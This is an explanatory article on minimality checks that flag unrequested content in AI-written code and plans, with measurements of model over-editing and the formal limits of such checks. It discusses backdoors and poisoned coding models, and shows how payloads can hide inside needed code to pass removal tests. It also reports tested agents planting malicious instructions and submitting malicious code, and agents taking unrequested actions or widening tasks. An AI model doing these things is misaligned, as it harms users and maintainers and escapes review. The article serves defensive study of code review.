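# Minimality checks for unrequested extra content in AI-generated code and plans

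## What a minimality check is and what it is meant to catch

A minimality check compares an AI system's output with what its task needed, then flags, removes or penalises *unrequested content*, which is any part of the output that the task neither asked for nor needs. Programmers want less of this content because a short change is easier to read and maintain than a long one. There is also a security reason. Anyone who wants to add a harmful function to a program has to put it somewhere, and the hope is that a program containing only what its task needs has no room for it.

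*When Models Edit Too Much* (Zhu, Lim and Kan, 2026) defines *over-editing* as changing more of existing code than the task requires, and gives an extreme but harmless example. The researchers introduced an off-by-one error into one line of a working Python function and asked 20 language models to repair it. Changing that line is enough for the function to pass all five of its tests. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, which validated the inputs, converted number types, masked missing values and resampled a curve. This version passed the same five tests, none of which required the additions. Among the models that repaired the function on all five attempts, each model's median patch inserted between 2 and 60 lines.

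Nobody suggests that any of those 60 lines did harm, but a reviewer has to read all of them to know whether they did. The five tests check only whether the function returns the right results, so they could still have passed if one of the lines had also copied the user's data to a stranger's server.

### The vocabulary

A programmer who receives such a repair usually looks at the *diff*, the list of lines added, removed or changed between two versions of a file or project. On the code-hosting site GitHub, the diff is part of a *pull request*, a proposed code change for a project's maintainers to review and merge. According to GitHub's *About pull requests*, reviewers discuss the change line by line while automated checks run, usually including the project's *test suite*. A test suite is a collection of small programs that each run a piece of the code and compare the result with the expected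 one, so it gives no information about behaviour its authors didn't think to test.

Extra content can also come in by reference, as a dependency or a permission. A *dependency* is a package of other people's code that a program loads to work. Dependencies often have dependencies of their own, so adding one line to a list of packages may bring in thousands of lines that nobody on the project has read. A *permission* is a right that a system grants to a program, such as the right to read a folder, open a network connection or spend money. An extra permission does nothing by itself, but it widens what the program could do later.

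The *payload* is the part of a program, configuration or plan that does the harm. It may do nothing until a set condition, the *trigger*, occurs, such as a certain date or a certain phrase in the input. A *backdoor* is hidden behaviour that gives someone access or control, often only under a trigger. The glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, defines it more briefly as "an undocumented way of gaining access to computer system". A passing test suite is weak evidence that a program has no backdoor, because a program whose backdoor needs a trigger behaves exactly like a clean one unless a test happens to supply that trigger.

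### Programs, configurations and action plans

Minimality checks also apply to configuration files, which control how software runs. These files can specify which packages to install, which network ports to open, and which accounts may read which data. Suppose someone asks for a configuration that lets a reporting tool read one database, and the model returns a file that lets the tool change every database on the server. The reports come out correctly either way, so ordinary use will never reveal the extra permissions.

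An *action plan* is the sequence of steps that an agent (a model that uses software tools) proposes or carries out. *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic's guide to one of its Claude models, warns that the model can occasionally take unrequested actions, such as drafting an email that nobody wanted or making defensive backup branches of a code project. These examples are mild, but a surplus step in a plan may already have happened by the time anyone looks, whereas a reviewer can delete surplus code before anyone runs it. Some steps, such as sending an email, can't be fully undone.

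### How a check decides

The oldest method is for a person or a model to read the diff and ask what each change is for. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, had coding agents justify every block of changed lines in their own final diffs and drop the blocks they could not justify. The quality of such a review depends on how well the reviewer understands the task and on whether the reviewer is honest, which matters when a model reviews its own changes.

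An automatic search for unused parts replaces the reader's judgement with an experiment. Goel and colleagues explain theirs with an invented patch. A function called parse_date should return an empty result when it receives empty text, and instead it stops with an error. The agent's patch contains four separate changes:

- the fix itself,
- a guard that checks the type of the input,
- a debugging message for the log,
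- a new name for a local variable.

The procedure undoes one change at a time, leaves the other three in place and reruns the tests. The test for empty text fails without the fix, but every test still passes without the guard, the message or the new name, so by this standard the task needed only the fix. Each removable block is a *unit*, and whatever decides that an output is acceptable (here the test suite, elsewhere a specification or a reviewer) is the *oracle*. Formal definitions of minimality build on the same procedure, so they also depend on the oracle. The guard may still be useful, because some users may pass the function a number where it expects text. No test covers that case, so the procedure cannot distinguish the guard from clutter.

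Other automatic searches run no tests and instead look for *dead code*, which is code that can never run or whose result is never used. A backdoor that hasn't been triggered yet is not dead code, because it can still run.

A different approach acts before the output exists, by penalizing extra content or taking away the means to use it. Zhu and colleagues trained models with a reward that penalizes excess changes in code repairs. A repair scores −0.2 if it fails its tests and 0.1 minus its excess if it passes. The excess is how much further the model's version is from the broken code than the known smallest fix is, with each distance expressed as a share of the function's length. A working repair with an excess above 0.3 therefore scores lower than a repair that fails.

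*Limits* work on capabilities instead of text. For agents that handle money but must never pay anyone, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends leaving out every tool that can transfer funds and providing one that only files a payment request for a human to approve or refuse. The guide also offers a written instruction against making payments, but notes that the instruction guides the model without enforcing anything. Without a transfer tool, an unrequested payment in the agent's plan cannot go through unless a human approves it, however the agent interprets its instructions. The general rule that a program or agent gets only the permissions its task requires is called *least privilege*.

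### Where unrequested content comes from

Extra content commonly comes from a model that overbuilds while trying to help. According to Anthropic, its models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 tend to create extra files, add needless abstractions and build in flexibility that nobody requested. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that this later model can similarly widen a task by adding steps or applying its own view of what the task should be. Among the most inflated repairs in their study, Zhu and colleagues found broad validation and fallbacks, complete rewrites of a calculation that needed one correction, changes to what the function returns, decorative additions to plots, and backup data written directly into the code. Much of this would be sensible in a new program but is out of place in a repair to a function that was nearly right. Anthropic's remedy is a sample instruction to make only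 changes that the user requested or that are clearly necessary. Such an instruction may reduce the extra content, but it is not a check, because it does not verify afterwards that the model complied.

An attacker may also have poisoned the model's training data with examples that teach it to write flawed code, perhaps only when a request contains a certain phrase. The person making the request sees nothing unusual in it, and the flaw can be as small as one unsafe setting.

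A sound model can also be misled by text it reads while working. A web page, bug report or code comment can contain hidden instructions for any AI system that processes it, a technique called *prompt injection*. An AI system can also write these instructions. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new models. Its *Incident Report* describes an agent under test that tried to leave malicious instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and execute them.

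A model might also add something for an aim of its own. The nearest case in the same report is a pull request from July 2026, in which an agent submitted malicious code to a public project and a human maintainer rejected it. The case fits only partly, because AISI concludes that the agent was trying to complete a security challenge its testers had set, and that nobody had told it to deceive anyone. The malicious code served the agent's assigned task but was of no use to the maintainers' software, so whether a minimality check would count it as surplus depends on whose task is the standard.

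Finally, an outsider may tamper with the package after the model has produced clean output, for instance by breaking into the account that publishes it. No review of the model's diff can find this, because the extra content is added after the review. The check would have to run on the finished package.

These sources differ widely in motive and in how hard they try to stay hidden. A minimality check compares the content with the task, so it can work without identifying the source. It treats an overbuilt plotting routine and a planted backdoor alike, as content the task didn't need. That is much of its appeal, and also why the argument for it needs some care.

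### The argument for minimality

As a defence against backdoors and other payloads, minimality rests on four premises:

1. A payload is content that the task does not need.
2. A check can tell needed content from unneeded content.
3. Ordinary output has little surplus, so an alarm means something.
4. Removing the surplus does little damage.

If the first two premises hold, removing everything the task doesn't need also removes the payload, and nobody has to recognise the payload as malicious. Unlike a scanner for malicious code, which relies on some idea of what malicious code looks like, a minimality check relies on an idea of the task, which the person who set it presumably has. The other two premises are about whether people have the resources to investigate what the check flags, and whether they can delete it without losing too much.

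The premise that payloads are unneeded clearly fits a date-parsing function that also sends files abroad, since it would parse dates just as well without the code that sends them. The premise is harder to apply when the harm lies in how a necessary line is written. A login routine has to compare passwords, and a version that accepts an extra password contains no separate block to remove. The word "undocumented" in NIST's definition does not resolve this difficulty, because undocumented behaviour can be in its own lines or in lines the program needs. Experiments with planted backdoors and records of real attacks provide evidence about which is more common.

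A minimality check depends on its oracle, the test or judgment used to decide whether content is needed. A weak test suite can pass a program even after something its users rely on has been removed. When an agent writes both the code and the tests, a test that exercises surplus code makes that code look necessary, because removing it makes the test fail. Human reviewers and written specifications miss different things, and for action plans the only oracle is often someone's opinion of what the request implied.

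The amount of surplus content in ordinary output matters because payloads are presumably rare. Suppose that one patch in 10,000 carries a payload, and that a check flags every such patch along with one in ten ordinary patches. Over 10,000 patches it would raise about 1,001 alarms, only one of them real, and reviewers would soon stop reading them. If it flagged only one in 1,000 ordinary patches, the real case would be one of about eleven alarms. These numbers are invented, but they show why measurements of innocent over-editing are relevant to detecting backdoors. They also show that a training penalty might improve security even if it had no effect on payloads, because reducing innocent surplus would make the payloads easier to spot.

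A check that automatically deletes surplus code doesn't need to distinguish harmful additions from harmless ones, because it removes both. It does assume that deletion does little harm, which depends on the kind of content removed as well as the amount. The code that GPT-5.4 added without any test requiring it included input validation, a standard protection against attackers. Deleting untested code could therefore remove a defence as well as a malicious payload. Researchers can measure how often this happens by stripping untested code out of real programs and seeing what breaks.

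## Definitions of minimality and what can be proved about them

A programmer who calls a patch minimal could mean any of three things, which Goel and colleagues distinguish because some are much harder to establish than others.

The *global minimum* is the patch with the fewest units among all patches that the oracle accepts. Most people probably mean this when they ask for the smallest possible fix. Finding it requires searching through combinations of candidate edits, and each additional edit doubles the number of combinations. Forty candidate edits have about 1.1 trillion combinations, each needing its own test run, so nobody can do this for a large project. The patch found could also be wrong if the oracle accepts incorrect patches.

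A patch is *1-minimal* if removing any single unit makes the oracle reject it. Checking a patch of forty units takes only forty test runs, because the definition covers only single-unit deletions. For the same reason, a patch can be 1-minimal even though a much shorter one exists. Suppose a model repairs an off-by-one error by rewriting the whole function in one unbroken block. The block is a single unit, and undoing it brings the error back, so the patch is 1-minimal however long it is.

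The *semantic minimum* is the smallest change in a program's behaviour that satisfies a specification. Renaming a variable counts as no change, because the program runs exactly as before. For the date parser described earlier, which should return an empty result when it receives empty text, the semantic minimum changes the result only for empty text. Finding such a patch requires a written specification and a constraint solver, a program that searches for solutions to a set of logical conditions. Few projects have such a specification. Programmers can use tests instead, but the repair may then pass them without doing what they were meant to check.

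Goel and colleagues chose 1-minimality for their measurements because it is the only one of the three that they could check at scale.

### Delta debugging

The standard method for reaching a 1-minimal result comes from debugging, where a programmer wants to find the small part of a large input that makes a program crash. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this search with an algorithm called *delta debugging*. It treats the input as a set of separate changes to an input that works, such as inserting one line or one character. A test on part of the input can reproduce the crash, not reproduce it, or give an unclear result.

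The algorithm proceeds as follows:

1. Split the changes into two groups of about equal size and test each group alone. If one group still causes the crash, discard the other and start again.
2. If no group causes the crash alone, leave out one group at a time and test what remains. If the crash still occurs, discard the group that was missing.
3. If that fails too, split the changes into twice as many groups and repeat.
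4. Stop when every group is a single change and leaving out any one of them loses the crash.

An earlier version of the article, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, works through an example with eight changes, where the crash needs changes 1, 7 and 8 together. The algorithm first tests the two halves, 1–4 and 5–8, and neither causes the crash alone. It then splits the changes into four pairs, and none of those causes the crash alone either. Next, it tries leaving out one pair at a time. Leaving out 1–2 loses the crash, but leaving out 3–4 does not, so the algorithm discards 3 and 4. It discards 5 and 6 for the same reason. It then tries the remaining four changes singly. It can discard change 2, but leaving out 1, 7 or 8 loses the crash, so it stops. The search took 19 different tests, compared with 256 possible combinations of eight changes.

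The result is guaranteed to be 1-minimal because the algorithm stops only after trying to remove each remaining change by itself. For *n* changes, it needs *n*² + 3*n* tests in the worst case and at most 2 log₂ *n* in the best case, in which one change alone causes the crash. For 1,000 changes, that is about a million tests in the worst case and about 20 in the best.

Practical cases can come close to the best case. A bug report for the Mozilla web browser described a crash when printing a certain page. In 139 test runs, Zeller reduced 95 recorded user actions to three and 896 lines of the page to one. Another run reduced a C program that crashed a compiler from 755 characters to 77. It removed every dispensable space and shortened a function's name from "mult" to "t". The test did not require readable names, so they were surplus by its standard.

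To trim a patch instead of a crashing input, one checks after each removal whether the oracle still accepts the patch, rather than whether the program still crashes.

### Scoring a patch

Goel and colleagues turn the idea into a score. Let S be the project with the whole patch applied, and S ⊖ u the same project with unit u undone. The oracle O gives 1 if it accepts a project and 0 if it rejects it. A unit's necessity is then

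n(u) = 1 − O(S ⊖ u),

which is 1 if the oracle needs the unit and 0 if it doesn't. *Necessity precision*, NP, is the average over all *k* units of the patch:

NP = (n(u₁) + n(u₂) + … + n(uₖ)) / k.

A patch has an NP of 1 exactly when it is 1-minimal.

The date-parsing patch described earlier needs only the fix to pass the tests, not the type guard, the debugging message or the renamed variable. Its NP is therefore (1 + 0 + 0 + 0)/4, or 1/4.

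Suppose a fifth unit sends every date the function reads to an outside server. The tests check only the function's results, so they pass with or without this unit. Its necessity is therefore 0, NP falls to 1/5, and the check flags it, as expected from the argument for minimality. But the unit gets the same score as the renamed variable, so a reviewer has four flagged units and no indication of which to read first.

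The result also depends on how close the changed lines are to each other. Goel and colleagues merge blocks of changed lines that have at most one unchanged line between them, and they count a newly created file as one unit. If the line that sends the dates were directly below the fix, they would form one unit. Undoing that unit would make the test fail, so the check would mark both lines as needed. Smaller units reduce this problem but produce more fragments that don't run on their own. If undoing a unit leaves code that can't be parsed, Goel and colleagues count the unit as needed.

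Next, suppose the patch contains only the fix, and the unwanted effect is inside it. The correct line returns an empty result if the text has fewer than one character. The tampered line does so if the text has fewer than six, so the function silently loses a date such as "5 May". No test contains a date that short. Undoing the line makes the test for empty text fail, so the check marks the line as needed and the patch gets a perfect score of 1/1.

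Removing smaller units would not help here, because the tampered line differs from the correct one in a single digit, and no deletion turns a six into a one. A removal test can find harm that someone added to necessary code, but not harm in how the necessary code itself is written. The global minimum doesn't separate the two lines either, since they are the same size. The semantic minimum would, because the tampered line changes the results for many more inputs, but only if somebody had written down what the function should do with short dates.

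Testing one unit at a time causes two further errors. The first is to count unneeded units as needed. Suppose one unit converts a date to another format and a second unit converts it back. Removing either one alone breaks the program, so both count as needed, although the program would work without the pair. Ruling out removable groups of every size would take up to 2ᵏ − 2 further test runs for *k* units, which makes the check as impractical as finding the global minimum. The opposite error occurs when two units do the same necessary job, because each looks unneeded while the other is present. A procedure that deletes units in turn will remove the one it tries first and keep the other, even if the other is faulty.

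### What no procedure can decide

More computing power or smaller units can solve some of these problems, but a few results from the theory of computation limit what any method can do, including a cleverer search.

No procedure can find the length of the shortest program for every task, even if the only tasks are printing given texts. Suppose such a procedure existed and was 10,000 characters long. Someone could then write a program that goes through all possible texts in order and uses the procedure to find and print the first one that no program under a million characters can print. This program would consist of the procedure and a few lines of searching, so it would be far shorter than a million characters. Yet it would print a text that no program that short can print, so the procedure cannot exist.

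If a program is not the shortest, a programmer can show this by producing a shorter one, but in general there is no way to confirm that a program is the shortest. When a program only has to pass a finite test suite within a time limit, a computer could in principle find the shortest one by trying every program in order of length until one passed. That search is too slow to be practical, and the shortest program that passes the tests may be a poor program for the task.

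The other limit, which concerns behaviour, is that no procedure can recognise dead code in every program. For any program P that prints nothing, we can write a new program that runs P and then prints "done". The printing line is dead code exactly when P runs forever. A procedure that could recognise dead code in every program could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

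Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 dissertation, extends the result to every non-trivial question about what programs do. A question is non-trivial if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. Examples are whether a program ever sends data to a stranger and whether it has a backdoor. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains a certain command.

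A removal test compares two versions of a program, one with the unit and one without. *Cure of Computer Viruses* proves that no procedure can always tell whether two versions are equivalent. The proof assumes that a procedure D can, then constructs two versions of a program that run D on themselves and do the opposite of what it reports. If D reports that they differ, neither prints anything, so they are equivalent.

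These theorems are about procedures that must give the right answer for every program. They leave plenty of room for procedures that sometimes give up or that err in a known direction. A compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the machine, can delete code that it can prove dead and leave everything else alone, so it misses some surplus but never changes what the program does. A strict reviewer who rejects every unit without a convincing justification has the opposite bias, and will throw out some code that was needed. (Real computers have finite memory, which makes such questions decidable in principle, but by listing more possible states than any machine could get through.)

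Even a procedure with unlimited power would need a specification of what the code must do. In an example from Zeller, random text of up to a million characters crashed the Unix tool flex. When the test checked only whether flex crashed, delta debugging reduced the text to 2,121 characters. When the test also required the crash to occur at the same point in the code, the smallest result was 6,749 characters. Roughly two thirds of the longer text was needed only to meet the added requirement.

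In patches, too, the share of code that looks unneeded depends on how need is checked. Goel and colleagues found that 33% of the code units in human developers' patches looked unneeded when checked only with the benchmark's own tests. The share fell to 3% when they also counted a unit as needed if removing it changed the program's behaviour on further inputs.

An oracle has to be strict about the behaviour that the task calls for, and only that behaviour. Zeller points out that a test which compares behaviour completely makes the entire input significant, apart from parts that have no effect. An oracle that required the date parser to behave exactly as the agent wrote it would classify the line that sends dates to a stranger as needed, because removing it changes what the program does. Knowledge of the behaviour that the task calls for therefore has to come from a source other than the output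 under review.

### Refinement and the seL4 kernel

A test suite samples behaviour. Eight characters of ordinary English text can take about 6.6 quadrillion forms, a test suite for a date parser may contain a few dozen of them, and a trigger needs only one. *Refinement*, a notion from formal verification, covers all of them. A program refines a specification if everything the program can do is something that the specification allows:

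behaviours(program) ⊆ behaviours(specification).

A mathematical argument about the code can prove such a statement without running the code on each input. Rice's theorem rules out a general procedure for all programs, but it still permits a proof about one program that people have designed to make the proof possible.

The best-known example is the seL4 kernel. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine everything else on the machine. *seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes a kernel with 8,700 lines of C code and 600 lines of assembler. A computer-checked proof links three descriptions of this kernel. The first is an abstract specification, which gives the effect of every request that a program can make to the kernel. The second adds the data structures and other implementation details that the final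 code should have. The third is the C code itself. The proof shows that each description refines the one before it, so any property of the abstract specification that can be stated as a condition on what is true before and after each operation also holds for the code.

The seL4 project now states that, in its verified configurations, the code behaves as specified "and nothing more". No test suite can justify the "nothing more" part, but the record so far supports it. In more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found a case where the verified code, about 10,000 lines, departs from its specification, although people have found defects in every class of unverified code around it.

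However, "nothing more" refers only to behaviour, so a program that refines its specification may still contain dead code, duplicate checks and functions twice as long as they need to be. Refinement rules out surplus behaviour only if the specification covers enough of the program's behaviour.

First, the specification has to mention every kind of effect that matters. A specification of the date parser that gave the correct result for every possible text would catch the tampered line, because the result for "5 May" would be wrong. It would not catch the line that sends dates to an outside server, because the results would still be right. To exclude that line, the specification must also state that the function does not use the network, write files or change anything else. The seL4 proofs have a gap of this sort because their model does not include time. According to seL4's *What the Proofs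 Assume*, the proof that secrets don't leak leaves out timing channels, through which one program learns something from how long another takes.

The proof also has to cover all the code that runs. The seL4 proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code (on ARM processors) are correct, and they don't cover the roughly 1,200 lines of start-up code that run first. They also assume that the hardware works as modelled and that devices with direct memory access behave correctly. An addition in any of these places would not contradict the theorem.

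A specification can also allow too much. Suppose it lets a program choose any 128-bit number as an encryption key. A program that always chooses the same number satisfies the specification, but anyone who reads the program learns the key. Computer scientists call this the refinement paradox. Refinement narrows down what a program may do, which is normally harmless, but secrecy depends on an outsider being unable to tell which of several things the program did. Klein and colleagues note that refinement does not carry every security property over from the specification to the code.

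Finally, the specification must be free of the unwanted behaviour. If it grants access to a second password, a perfect proof will establish that the program accepts that password. Trustworthy Systems, the research group that published the proof, writes in *The Proof* that formal proofs "prove exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". The group dealt with part of the problem by proving separately that the specification guarantees integrity (no program can change data without permission) and confidentiality (no program can read data without permission). The seL4 project still runs tests on the verified code, partly to confirm that the specification describes what the developers intended.

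### Why minimal and safe are different properties

The tampered date parser shows that a minimal program can be unsafe. The task needs the program's only unit, yet the program still loses dates. The problem does not require an attacker, because a careless programmer could have typed the same wrong digit.

A safe program also need not be minimal. Its surplus code may be harmless clutter, such as a debugging message, but the more troublesome kind protects against misuse. Suppose a function receives the name of a report and returns the file, but first refuses any name that doesn't refer to a file inside the reports folder. The test suite covers three requests for ordinary reports, and all three succeed. They still succeed with the check removed, so by the definition above the check is unneeded. Yet deleting it may let anyone who can guess a file name read other files on the server. Goel and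 colleagues ran into a similar problem when they pruned patches automatically. Most of the needed code that they deleted by mistake handled situations that no test covered.

A removal test cannot distinguish a protective check from a backdoor with a trigger unless its oracle includes the unusual inputs on which they act, and tests seldom contain those inputs. Otherwise, a person or a model has to read the code to find out whether it refuses something it should refuse, as a protective check does, or grants something it should not, as a backdoor does.

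Formal verification can justify deleting a check more soundly. According to seL4's *What the Proof Implies*, the proof established many invariants, properties that always hold while the kernel runs, and developers can use these to tell which checks they can safely omit. If a proof shows that no file name from outside the folder can ever reach the function, the check is redundant. A test suite that passes without the check is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that none of the tests tried such a name.

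Minimality checks are still useful despite these limits. In *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, Evans (2017) considers the same kind of theorem for malware detectors. Perfect detection is impossible for general-purpose computers, but Evans replies that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that the sensible aim is a method that works well in practice. In the five-unit patch, a removal test can show the reviewer, without recognising any harm, that four of the units have no support from the tests, including the line that sends dates to a stranger. An attacker who expects the test would have to fit the payload into code that the task needs, which leaves less room and may be harder to do without breaking something.

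A clean result tells the reviewer much less. Anyone who treats an NP of 1 as clearance would approve the tampered date parser.

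## How much unrequested content coding models produce

A minimality check can help reviewers find payloads only if ordinary output contains little surplus. Several studies from 2026 measured how much surplus coding models produce without planted payloads, and their results look contradictory. Some found that models rewrote much of a function to correct a single symbol. The largest found that agents' code is about as necessary as human developers' code. Much of the conflict arises because the studies counted different things.

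### Repairs with a known smallest fix

Extra content is easiest to measure when researchers already know the smallest correct answer. Zhu and colleagues took 400 working Python functions from BigCodeBench, a public collection of programming tasks with tests, and broke each one in one or two small ways, for example by changing "less than" to "less than or equal to". They kept a broken function only if it failed the original tests. The known repair reverses the damage and never changes more than two lines. In half of the tasks, it changes a single token (a name, number, operator or other basic element of program text).

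Let C be the broken function, G the known repair and M the model's version. The distance d(X, Y) is the number of tokens that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn X into Y, divided by the token count of the longer one. The *excess edit distance* of the model's version is then

E(M) = d(M, C) − d(G, C).

Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one of them is wrong. The known repair changes only that token, so its distance from the broken version is 1/100, or 0.01. A model that corrects the token and also adds 60 new ones makes 61 changes and produces a 160-token version, so its distance is 61/160, or 0.38. The excess is the difference between the two distances, 0.37.

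Zhu and colleagues tested 50 combinations of model and reasoning setting with a plain request to fix the function. Among repairs that passed the tests, the average excess was 0.195. The known repairs had an average distance of 0.017, so the models changed roughly twelve times as much as needed. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning repaired 91% of the functions with an excess of 0.06, while GPT-5.5 at its high reasoning setting repaired 82% with an excess of 0.30. GPT-5.4, which produced the 60-line repair of a one-line error, had an average excess of 0.33 without extended reasoning and 0.39 with it.

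These averages hide a wide spread. In a larger run, five leading models produced 8,195 repairs that passed their tests. About a third were no larger than the known fix, while 530 had an excess of at least 0.5. GPT-5.5 then labelled what the models had done in those 530 cases:

| Kind of over-editing | Share of the 530 repairs | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive generalization | 64.2% | Added broad validation, checks or fallbacks |
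| Data-flow rewrite | 63.2% | Solved the task afresh instead of correcting the existing solution |
| Contract drift | 34.7% | Changed the function's outputs, its side effects or the data it modifies |
| Feature accretion | 23.6% | Added polish to plots or reports |
| Dependency fallback | 3.2% | Added backup resources or data written into the code |

These shares cover only the most inflated repairs, and they add up to more than 100% because one repair can have several labels. GPT-5.5 also labelled all 8,195 repairs, marking about a quarter as having defensive additions and about a fifth as having contract drift.

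Contract drift matters most for security because it changes what the program does. In one task, a function was supposed to write each measurement of processor use on its own line in a file. GPT-5.5 fixed the bugs but also made the function write all the measurements as a single list. The tests still passed, but another program that read the file line by line would probably have failed. Contract drift is also the least certain of the five labels, because five models applying the same definitions to a sample agreed only moderately on it.

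Two checks with human readers support the distance measure. Three experienced programmers compared 100 pairs of working repairs for ease of review. When a majority preferred one repair, it was the one with the smaller excess 95% of the time. In a separate audit of 100 repairs with a high excess, a reader found needless edits in 79 and a valid alternative fix in 17, and could not decide about four.

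*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (Chai et al., 2026) measures *edit precision*, the share of a model's changed lines that were necessary to repair the bugs. If a model changes ten lines and one of them is enough for the repair, precision is 1/10. The metric allows up to two extra lines per bug for solutions that need slightly more lines than the original. The main test set contains 5,751 programs, each with one to four single-line bugs that language models inserted and the researchers confirmed with tests.

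All nine models had instructions to edit as little as possible. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking had the highest pass rate, with 79.0% of its programs passing all tests, but its edit precision was only 45.0%. GPT-5.1-Codex had a pass rate of 76.1% and a precision of 39.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked below both on tests, with a pass rate of 75.7%, but its precision was 71.8%.

These figures describe fairly hard cases, because the researchers removed 1,838 programs that at least seven of the nine models repaired perfectly. Newer models did better on a smaller set with longer bugs, some of them in files from real projects, but the gap between models remained. On that set, GPT-5.5 had a pass rate of 84.3% and a precision of 60.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had a pass rate of 85.1% and a precision of 77.8%.

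Chai and colleagues inspected repairs that passed the tests but contained extra edits. Of those edits, 67% changed code that was already correct and only 10% added redundant checks. Defensive additions were far more common in the table above. The instruction to edit minimally may explain part of this difference, and the table also covers only extreme cases.

### Tasks that need no change

Sometimes a bug report requires no new code, because reports can stay open after somebody has fixed the bug and several users may report the same one. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (Gloaguen, Mündler et al., 2026) cites an estimate that duplicates can account for up to 49% of bug reports.

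Their experiment used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with the developers' fix and tests. The researchers applied the fix, then gave the agent the old bug report. Any change to executable code counted as a failure, but agents were free to add tests, comments or documentation. Across five models, agents changed the code in 35 to 65% of cases.

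The agents worked in favourable conditions, since they could run the project's tests and read its history, where the most recent entry was the fix. When the researchers removed the history and the prepared test environment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made needless edits in 50% of cases, up from 35%.

Failure to notice the fix explains only some of the needless edits. GPT-5.4 classified the actions in Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, and its agreement with human readers was fair but imperfect. In about a quarter of the runs with needless edits, the agent had acknowledged that the bug was already fixed. In 87% of them, it changed code to address a similar problem instead of the reported one. Some of these unrequested changes may have been improvements.

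The same agents also left code alone when it needed work. In 150 further tasks, the project contained an attempted fix that had not removed the bug, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 left the code unchanged in 71% of them. A general tendency to edit too much cannot explain both results. The agents were poor at telling finished code from unfinished code, which a model must be able to do to check its own output for unneeded content.

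Users who keep asking for improvements can make the problem worse. In *Your Wish Is My Commit*, Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues (2026) gave five models 60 small Java codebases that left little room for improvement: 50 short algorithms and ten highly graded student projects. A simulated user then asked ten times in a row for further refactoring (restructuring code without changing its behaviour), without naming a target. The models left the code unchanged in only 454 of the 3,000 turns.

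On the short algorithms, the changes before the first such turn totaled 8 times the length of the original code for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 31 times for GPT-5.4. On the student projects, which were much longer, they totaled between half and nine tenths of the original length. Most of the improvement in measured code quality came in the first turn. Claude Opus 4.8 stopped soonest on the short algorithms, after about three turns on average, but it resumed when the user asked again and made further changes totaling 6.7 times the original length.

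The user asked for all of this, so the later edits were unneeded but not strictly unrequested. Jiang and colleagues also chose a demanding user, and few real sessions contain ten vague requests in a row. The result is better evidence that agents seldom refuse pointless work than that ordinary patches are bloated.

### Patches to real projects

Goel and colleagues studied surplus in complete patches, where nobody knows the smallest possible fix. They collected 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, all working through the GitHub Copilot CLI agent. Of these, 6,728 solved tasks from SWE-bench Verified, and the other 932 solved tasks from DeepSWE, a set of 113 longer tasks in five programming languages. They ran their removal test on every patch, undoing one unit at a time.

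On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed less code than the developers did, with a ratio of 0.86 for blocks of executable code. For all changed lines outside test files, the ratio is 1.09. Including the models' test files raises it to 2.33, but that makes the models appear to edit far more than they do, because the tests the developers wrote are left out.

Extra edits are those that the task's tests did not need, or could not judge because the edits were themselves tests. Of these, 61% were in test files, 21% were code, 13% were documentation, and the rest were comments or formatting. A project may well want the additional tests. When Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code, the agents' tests caught 68% of them, compared with 46% for the projects' existing tests in the same files. On DeepSWE, where most tasks call for new features, code made up 58% of the extra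 edits.

Agent patches on SWE-bench Verified had an average necessity precision (the share of units needed to pass the tests) of 0.887 for code, so about 11% of the code units in the average patch were unneeded. Pooling the units from all patches gives a much higher unneeded share of 26% (3,987 of about 15,200). The figures differ because 56% of the patches contain only one code unit. Undoing that unit brings back the original bug, so it always counts as needed, which raises the average precision. Among patches with at least two code units, about a quarter of the units in the average patch were unneeded.

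Developers' patches scored slightly lower, at 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models left significantly less unneeded code than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three, all versions of Gemini Flash, left more. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of tasks, about 81%, but Claude left 0.34 unneeded units of code per task and Gemini left 1.23. On DeepSWE, agents and developers scored about the same, at 0.797 and 0.785. Models that solved more tasks there tended to leave more unneeded code.

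Very little of this code was left over from debugging. Only 154 of the 3,987 units (4%) came from steps where the agent was exploring the problem or trying to reproduce it, while 83% came from steps where it was writing the fix. So deleting forgotten test scripts and debugging messages would remove almost none of the surplus.

### What the unneeded code does

A unit can pass as unneeded simply because the tests are too weak. To examine this, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short programs that called the changed code with further inputs. They ran these programs on the agent's full patch, on the same patch without the unit, and on the developer's patch. The 3,559 unneeded units that they could examine this way divide as follows:

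- For 1,263 units (35%), the developer's patch behaved like the agent's full patch. The unit did something that the developer had also done, and no test covered it.
- For 1,586 units (45%), the developer's patch behaved like the agent's patch without the unit, so the agent had added or changed behaviour that the developer had left alone.
- For 302 units (8%), the results were mixed or the developer's patch matched neither version.
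- For 408 units (11%), removal made no difference to any result.

Removal therefore changed the program's behaviour for 89% of the units, so a reviewer can't dismiss them as clutter. The second group matters most here because a planted payload would probably belong to it. The payload would change behaviour that no test covers, and the developer's patch would contain nothing like it.

The researchers then applied a stronger oracle. It also counts a unit as needed if removing it changes the patch's behaviour and the full patch behaves the same as the developer's. The agents' average rose from 0.887 to 0.925, while the developers' rose from 0.864 to 0.970, so the agents went from 2.3 percentage points ahead to 4.5 behind.

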